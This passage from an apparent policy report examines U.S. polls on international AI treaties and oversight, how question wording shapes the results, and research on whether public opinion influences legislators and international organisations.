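The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey of 1,202 adults, conducted between 30 July and 7 August 2025, that included a question about a treaty against autonomous weapons. The treaty was favoured by 74 per cent. Between 74 and 81 per cent found the supporting arguments convincing, and between 60 and 64 per cent found the opposing arguments convincing, including the argument that enemies who kept such weapons could gain the upper hand. At least 38 per cent must therefore have supported the treaty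 despite finding the most persuasive objection convincing.

This is better evidence of considered support than a yes or no answer. But respondents give up nothing by calling an argument convincing, and the most persuasive argument on each side convinced at least 45 per cent of them. Some of those convinced had probably weighed the two arguments, while others may find most well-written arguments convincing.

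An earlier Maryland survey of 3,610 registered voters, conducted from 16 to 23 February 2024, measured support for an international agency for AI in general. Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described a treaty under which member countries would set rules for large-scale AI programs, such as a requirement that human operators can always shut them down. An agency would inspect the countries' projects and help to fix problems. Members would have to disclose information and accept inspections, and would press other countries to do the same. Seventy-seven per cent of respondents wanted the United States to work for such a treaty, including 71 per cent of Republicans and 84 per cent of Democrats.

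The proposal to allow foreign inspectors into American data centres had more than twice the support that Fathom found for coordination that meant giving up American control, even though inspections would also be a considerable loss of control. The Maryland researchers presented inspection as a duty for every member, while Fathom asked specifically about what the United States would give up. The Maryland briefing also mentioned a survey in which more than half of AI experts saw at least a 5 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes, though it added that other experts found such fears unrealistic. Respondents were only recommending that their government work towards a treaty, which is easier to support than signing one. Because the surveys differed in these ways and were two years apart, nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

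The Maryland result is a reasonable guide to what Americans might accept after a fair explanation. Fathom's may be a better guide to what they would accept in a political fight, where opponents describe the treaty too. The L-5 Society, for example, gave senators a one-sided case against the Moon Agreement.

| What Americans were judging | Survey | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty against autonomous weapons, enforced by a UN agency | Kull and colleagues, 2024 | 81% |
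| Treaty and agency to inspect large AI projects | Kull and colleagues, 2024 | 77% |
| Treaty against autonomous weapons, enforced by an international agency | Program for Public Consultation, 2025 | 74% |
| Shared safety standards with other countries | AI Policy Institute, 2026 | 55% |
| Coordinating with other countries, or acting independently | Balara, 2026 | 51% |
| Coordinating on AGI, or keeping full American control | Fathom, 2026 | 49% |
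| Coordinating to slow AGI | Axios, 2026 | 47% |
| The same, with the United States ceding control | Axios, 2026 | 34% |

### Compared with what?

Support for a policy can depend heavily on the alternative offered. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 per cent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 per cent to 21. The same people answered both questions, so a pollster could truthfully report either that most voters want a ban or that few do.

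Fathom and Fox News both asked people to choose between coordination and the United States acting on its own. Acting on its own might mean a strict American law or no law at all, so someone who mainly wants strict rules could have chosen either option, depending on which of these they imagined.

The AI Policy Institute also asked eight questions about federal oversight of AI, and support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent. The institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) show that the questions described different policies and that nearly everyone in the sample answered all eight. Support was lowest for government testing of models for national security risks and highest for mandatory standards when the only alternative was no regulation. The institute presents these results as evidence that support survives changes in wording, but to isolate the effect of wording, it would have had to describe one policy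 in two ways and show each version to a random half of the sample.

Still, a majority supported federal oversight in all eight versions, so the finding does not depend on one favourable question. The least popular version had 59 per cent in favour and 23 per cent opposed. Support for shared standards with other countries was slightly lower than for any of the eight, with 55 per cent in favour and 26 per cent opposed.

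### Why wording matters so much

Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of mostly American and British research, warn that survey results depend heavily on how researchers frame the questions, whom they ask and when. This is especially true of AI governance, because few people have settled opinions about it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 per cent of American voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. People who have given a subject so little thought may base their answers on whatever the question mentions, such as China, allies or a loss of control.

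Some people also tend to agree with any statement a pollster reads them. Suppose 20 people in every hundred do this. If 83 per cent of the whole sample agree with a statement, 63 of the other 80 agree with it, or 79 per cent, still a large majority. If only 55 per cent agree, 35 of the other 80 do, or 44 per cent, which is less than half. The AI Policy Institute's three agree-or-disagree statements, which came with no opposing argument, drew 82 to 86 per cent agreement. Its three questions on single federal proposals included objections and drew 59 to 71 per cent. The policies differed too, but a habit of agreeing probably accounts for some of the gap.

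Answers can depend as much on what a poll calls the partners as on the policy. Gallup let people choose between working with a larger group of allies, working with a smaller group of allies and working independently. Only 19 per cent of Republicans chose independence, compared with about 60 per cent in the Fox News poll. "Allies" sounds friendlier than "other countries", which could include China. However, Gallup asked about developing AI, not regulating it, and two of its three options involved cooperation.

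Americans had little confidence in the UN to manage AI in 2018, yet 77 per cent of Republicans supported the 2024 Maryland proposal, which named a UN agency with the right to inspect members' weapons. People may accept the UN as the enforcer of a treaty they like without trusting it in general. The later Maryland report mentions only an "international agency" and shows 7 points less support, so there is no sign here that naming the UN reduced support much. The samples and years differed, though, and only a survey that varied the name at random could settle whether it affects support.

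Leaving out an answer option can create opinions or hide them. Fathom let people say that they were both excited and concerned about AI. 35 per cent chose that answer, while 40 per cent were excited and 23 per cent concerned. The AI Policy Institute asked which feeling was stronger and found 18 per cent more excited and 56 per cent more concerned. The samples differed, but many people who feel both probably say they are more concerned when they have to choose. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) avoided the problem by recording spoken answers, and the largest group, 33 per cent, was concerned but had mixed feelings.

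A neutral option has a similar effect on questions about regulation. Voice of the People's *Artificial Intelligence* cites a University of Massachusetts poll in which 58 per cent agreed that government should strictly regulate AI, 17 per cent disagreed and 24 per cent did neither. Without a neutral option, that 24 per cent would have had to answer differently. RAND's respondents could choose "none of the above" but not "don't know".

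The share of undecided respondents does not explain why some polls found more support for international coordination than others. Among people who took a side, support was 51 per cent in the Fox News poll, where almost nobody was undecided, 54 per cent in Fathom's, where about 10 per cent chose neither side, and 68 per cent in the AI Policy Institute's, where 19 per cent were unsure. The institute's higher figure probably has more to do with its question, because opposing shared standards is a stronger position than preferring to act independently, which was the alternative in the other two polls.

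### Who answers, and who pays

Most of these surveys used opt-in panels, whose members volunteer to answer questions online. Pollsters can weight the answers to match the population on age, education or past votes, but not on everything that makes someone join a panel. A margin of error covers only chance variation in who is sampled, and it assumes that the sample behaves like a random one. The response rate in the 2025 Maryland survey was 7.9 per cent.

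In 2023 the AI Policy Institute had the polling company YouGov repeat some of the institute's questions, and the results were reassuringly close. But YouGov's panel also consists of volunteers, so both sets of results could share a bias. The Fox News poll is a better check because the pollsters drew names at random from a list of voters and mostly interviewed people by telephone. They also found opinion on coordination nearly evenly divided, so Fathom's panel is unlikely to have caused the split.

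Sponsors choose what to ask and which answers to publicise. Fathom takes no donations from companies, but it has a policy to promote. Its press release, *Americans Want Trust, Accountability, and Independent Expertise as AI Guardrails*, connects the survey to state bills on the independent verification of AI products. The finding that people trust independent experts most therefore suits Fathom better than the finding that support for coordination falls. The Future of Life Institute reports that nearly three-quarters of Americans want slow, heavily regulated development, which fits both the institute's own campaign and Fathom's 83 per cent. A sponsor's interest is a reason to read the question closely, and a result that goes against that interest deserves somewhat more confidence.

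### A checklist, tried on one question

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) give the full wording of its question about the United States "working with other countries on shared safety standards for advanced AI". Of the respondents, 55 per cent supported this, 26 per cent opposed it and 19 per cent were unsure.

1. What is the alternative? The question offers none. The opponents may include people who want strict American standards and people who want no standards.
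2. Which costs does it mention? It mentions slower development, foreign influence over American companies, and a China that continues without restrictions. Respondents therefore had reason to imagine an agreement without China, and might answer differently about one that included it.
3. What would the international body do? The question compares the standards to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation safety. International inspectors visit nuclear plants, but national regulators certify aircraft, so respondents could have imagined either arrangement.
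4. Can people say that they don't know? They can, and 24 per cent of women and 14 per cent of men did. Support was 48 per cent among women and 62 per cent among men, and greater uncertainty among women accounts for most of that difference.
5. Who answered, and who paid? The institute used an opt-in panel and wrote the questions itself. The margin of error is 4.2 points, which puts support between about 51 and 59 per cent if the panel is otherwise representative. The institute also gave the opponents' case as much space as the supporters'.
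6. Does the published summary match the question? The institute's chart labels the item "Coordinate with allies on standards". Allies appear in the supporters' argument, but the question itself is about "other countries".

The 55 per cent is fairly good evidence that a narrow majority of likely voters, after hearing the main objections, would let their government negotiate common standards. It is weak evidence that they want an international agency to inspect American companies, because they were not asked about one.

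## Does public opinion affect which body is chosen?

A narrow majority for shared AI standards matters only if it changes what governments do. Many researchers now think that public opinion influences international bodies, although the field long assumed that most people knew and cared little about foreign affairs unless they felt directly threatened (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2025). *Public opinion and international organizations* describes four routes for this influence, each of which works only under certain conditions.

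| Route | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Elections | Voters care who governs a technology, know where their leaders stand and vote on it, and leaders know this |
| Ratification | An agreement needs the legislature's approval, and legislators follow the public |
| Bargaining | Foreign governments believe that opinion at home limits what a negotiator can sign |
| Compliance | People and governments obey a body more readily if the public accepts it |

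### Showing polls to legislators

The most direct way to find out whether leaders respond to public opinion is to randomly assign them different polls to read. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2020), in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, did this with members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset. In the invented crisis, ten armed men came through a tunnel to take hostages, and some escaped back to Lebanon. Security officials disagreed about whether to attack the group's bases. Some legislators read that more than 75 per cent of voters wanted an attack and that citizens were demonstrating for it, while others read that the public was just as strongly against it. Support for an attack was 16 percentage points higher among legislators who read that the public wanted one.

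Only 87 of the 288 current and former members whom the researchers could contact answered, according to the article's *Supplementary Information*, and only about 21 of them held seats at the time. With two groups of about 43 people, the margin of error on the difference could be as large as 21 points. The result is more convincing because other experiments found similar effects. Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia found that British parliamentarians' support for military patrols in the South China Sea rose by 19 points when they learned that the public was in favour. A similar experiment with American military officers about an operation in Somalia found a difference of 15 points.

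The effect was smaller when the issue was real and familiar. Peez and Bethke (2023), in *Does Public Opinion on Foreign Policy Affect Elite Preferences?*, showed some American foreign policy practitioners actual polls in favour of tougher sanctions on Russia. Support for tougher sanctions was 76.3 per cent among those who saw the polls and 68.0 per cent among those who did not. Peez and Bethke suggest that many of the 253 participants already knew what the public thought, and that support was already too high to rise much further.

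Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because officials have strong reasons for and against using them. *Atomic Responsiveness* reports an experiment in which 103 British parliamentarians and more than 800 British and American government employees imagined advising their leader after an Iranian chemical attack had killed thousands of troops. When a poll showed 81 per cent of the public in favour of a nuclear response, 35 per cent of the parliamentarians were likely to advise one, compared with 19 per cent when the poll showed 81 per cent opposed. Among the American employees, the figures were 57 and 34 per cent. In a scenario where North Korea had already used nuclear weapons, the poll shifted the figures by only 9 to 11 percentage points, and the effect was statistically significant only among the British employees.

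These experiments are good evidence that polls can influence people who make or advise on policy, but they were all about force or sanctions, and none asked legislators to choose between a national and an international body. Their polls were also more lopsided than most polls on AI. In the nuclear experiment, a 62-point difference in public support changed parliamentarians' support by 16 points, or about a quarter of a point for each point of public support. If legislators responded to AI polls at the same rate, the Fox News result of 51 to 49 would barely change their support. Compared with an evenly split poll, Maryland's 77 per cent for an inspection treaty would raise legislators' support by about 7 points, while Fathom's 34 per cent for coordination that cedes American control would lower it by about 4. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that a lobbyist's choice of poll could matter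 more than a real change in opinion.

### Do leaders know what the public wants?

Outside an experiment, leaders often misjudge public opinion. Between 2004 and 2024, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, an American think tank, surveyed 13,687 members of the public and 4,852 foreign policy leaders, including officials, academics, journalists and lobbyists. On 24 questions, the leaders estimated how many Americans held a particular view, and their average estimate was close on only one. Their estimates barely correlated with actual opinion (0.06). In studies of domestic issues, the equivalent correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.97.

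When leaders were wrong, they mostly thought the public was more isolationist than it was. In 2004, for instance, 80 per cent of them underestimated public support for joining the International Criminal Court. In a 2018 experiment, NATO's endorsement of an imaginary military intervention raised public support for it by 19 points, but leaders' estimates of that support rose by only 4.

British politicians may rely on similar guesses. Heaton, writing for the University of East Anglia, describes the "Daily Mail test", in which MPs imagine how a tabloid might present a policy before deciding on it. The university's research suggests that politicians' assumptions about the media's influence shape foreign policy more than the coverage does.

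A government might therefore reject an international body because it wrongly expects a public backlash. Nobody has shown that this has happened with AI. But an American official who assumed that voters firmly opposed international AI rules would be wrong, since Americans had no clear preference in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment.

### Bargaining with an eye on home

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. A government bargains with other governments at one level and with its own legislature, parties and interest groups at the other, and a deal has to satisfy both. Putnam defined a country's win-set as all the deals that would win approval at home, and two countries can agree only if their win-sets overlap.

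Hostile public opinion at home can strengthen a negotiator, but too much of it prevents agreement. Suppose two countries, West and East, are negotiating over an inspection agency whose powers are rated from 0 to 10. East's legislature will approve 4 or more, and West's will approve 6 or less, so any deal from 4 to 6 is possible. If West's public turns against inspectors and its legislature lowers its limit to 4, the only possible deal is 4. That outcome benefits West's government if it wanted a weak agency. If the limit falls to 3, no deal is possible.

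Domestic constraints shaped the radio treaties, as in Britain in 1903 and the United States in 1927, but they came from the law and from companies rather than from mass opinion. Public alarm after the *Titanic* sank affected when radio laws passed more than who made them.

Small groups have sometimes mattered more than the general public. The L-5 Society helped stop the Moon Agreement in the United States, although most voters had probably never heard of the treaty. Delegates who divided up orbital positions in the 1980s had even less reason to think about voters. *Popular internationalism and international organization* (2025) describes much of global governance as led by elites and reliant on expert judgment, which is true of most of the bargaining over radio and space.

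Public opinion can give a negotiator leverage only if foreign governments believe that it matters. The nuclear experiment supports this. In its imaginary war between India and Pakistan, Pakistan had already used nuclear weapons. When Indians strongly supported a nuclear response, 82 per cent of the American employees thought India's prime minister was likely to prefer one, compared with 61 per cent when Indians strongly opposed it.

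A government that believes a threat may still refuse to give way. Chubb (2024), in *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, surveyed 799 international affairs experts in nine countries about imaginary crises with China. A large majority considered Chinese public opinion a significant factor. Yet when Beijing issued public threats and allowed demonstrations in these scenarios, the experts' views on policy generally moved against what Beijing wanted.

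### Avoiding the legislature

Voting on treaties gives legislators a more definite influence over the choice than polls have. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the US senators present, so an AI treaty would normally need support from both parties. Six in ten Republican voters in the Fox News poll wanted the United States to act independently. Republican senators who followed those voters could defeat a treaty even if most Americans favoured it.

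Governments can avoid the risk that a legislature will reject a treaty by choosing an arrangement that does not need ratification. A General Assembly resolution created the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI, and the Artemis Accords are not legally binding. The legislature's power to refuse may therefore make governments more likely to choose a weak arrangement over a strong one. It is hard to tell how often this happens, because governments that choose a weak body usually have other reasons to do so.

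### Do people obey bodies they accept?

Many scholars expect public confidence to help international bodies after governments have created them. Clark, Mikulaschek and Morse explain that confidence helps keep member states involved and encourages them to comply, while countries may withdraw from a body that lacks public support or set up an alternative to it. Lundgren and Tallberg similarly argue that people are more likely to comply with AI regulation that matches their preferences, though their experiment measured preferences, not compliance.

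Most rules made by international bodies apply to governments and companies, so public acceptance can affect compliance only indirectly. Even if Croatian listeners think highly of the ITU, Italian transmitters can still interfere with their radio reception. The United States undermined Intelsat's monopoly because American companies wanted to compete, and public confidence had little to do with it.

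A general loss of confidence does not explain recent attacks on international organisations either. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023), in *Legitimacy and Communication in Global Governance*, find no long-term decline in how legitimate citizens consider these organisations, although views differ between countries, organisations and periods. Confidence could still have fallen in a particular country before it left an organisation, for example in Britain before it left the EU.

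Public acceptance may matter more when ordinary people can break the rules. Iranians went on using Starlink terminals despite the ITU board's finding. Anyone with a suitable computer can download an open AI model and use it privately. Rules on the use of such models would therefore depend heavily on people's willingness to follow them, while rules for a few large data centres would depend much more on the companies that own them.

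### Leaders shape opinion too

Leaders in government, political parties, business, civil society, the media and research tend to have more confidence in international organisations than other citizens do. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers surveyed 599 of these leaders in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States, and compared their answers with those of nearly 9,000 citizens. On a scale from 0 (no confidence) to 3 (a great deal), the leaders' average confidence in six organisations was 1.8, compared with 1.4 among citizens.

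The gap was largest for the UN, at 0.6, and smallest for the World Trade Organization, at 0.3. In the Philippines, citizens had slightly more confidence than leaders. The gap for people's own national governments was also 0.4, so leaders may trust institutions in general more. In nearly every comparison, trust in domestic institutions helped explain the gap in confidence in international ones. However, the researchers chose the leaders by quota, so the results may not hold for all leaders in these countries.

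Trusting existing international organisations does not necessarily make people want AI governed internationally, since someone can trust the World Health Organization and still want their own country to make the rules for AI.

Leaders can also change how much confidence the public has in an organisation. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2021), in *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations*, report an experiment with nearly 10,000 people in Britain, Germany and the United States. Some people read a sentence in which their government, civil society groups or the organisation itself praised or criticised the organisation for either how democratic it was or how well it solved problems. A control group read no such sentence. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10.

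In the conclusion to *Legitimacy Politics*, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023) report that criticism changed people's confidence in international organisations more than praise did. Governments and civil society groups were more persuasive than the organisations, which gained no public confidence by praising themselves but lost some when they admitted faults. Messages changed confidence in the IMF, the UN and the World Trade Organization more often than in the EU and NAFTA, the North American trade agreement, probably because people had already heard more arguments about the last two and had firmer views on them.

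Few people have firm views on the UN's new AI bodies, so White House criticism of them might have more effect than anything the UN says in their favour. But the experiment presented each message alone, and in a real dispute people would hear several. Separate experiments on messages from political parties found the clearest effects among American Democrats, who are unlikely to take their view of the UN from a Republican president.

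Governments and voters therefore influence each other, so agreement between a government and its supporters does not show who persuaded whom. The Trump administration rejected international control of AI in September 2025, and in May 2026 most Republican voters wanted the United States to act independently. The voters may have followed the administration, or the administration may have known that they already held this view. Surveys that questioned the same voters before and after a leader changed position would be better evidence. Dellmuth and Tallberg leave this mutual influence to future research.

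### Would anyone vote on it?

Foreign policy can win or lose votes. Tomz and colleagues also asked Israeli and American citizens to choose between imaginary parties or candidates, and security policy mattered about as much as economic policy. But the parties in the Israeli survey were hawkish or dovish, a distinction most voters there understand. Whether an AI inspector should work for a national regulator or an international agency is a much more obscure question.

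Sceptics can also point out that AI has rarely decided votes. In the poll Jain reported, only 6 per cent of American voters named it among their two most important issues. In *The public legitimacy of artificial intelligence governance*, Lünich and Starke (2026) reviewed surveys from many countries and found that public awareness was uneven and AI governance was only beginning to become a political issue.

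That may have changed in autumn 2026. On 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. By the end of the month, Quinnipiac had published a poll on AI, AP-NORC had carried out another, and the heads of two AI companies had asked the UN Security Council for safeguards. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that AI is moving from a specialist concern into mass politics, and that public preferences increasingly limit which rules elected officials can credibly pursue.

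However, Americans were worried about safety, jobs and the speed of development, and any of these worries could lead them to demand a national law. There is no good evidence that voters rank international oversight among their priorities. Pollsters usually ask whether people approve of it, not whether it would change their vote. Fathom's survey comes closest to measuring priorities because it asked about many principles at once. It found much less support for international cooperation to manage a slowdown than for the slowdown itself.

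Even if AI became a major election issue, a candidate might gain little from taking a position on international oversight. If 20 per cent of voters chose mainly on AI, and a fifth of those cared most about whether the rules were national or international, they would make up 4 per cent of the electorate. If they divided 51 to 49, as voters did in the Fox News poll, taking the more popular position would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to a candidate's margin. Within either party, where voters divided about 60 to 40, it would add 0.8 points. That could decide a close primary, and it would push Republican and Democratic candidates in opposite directions.
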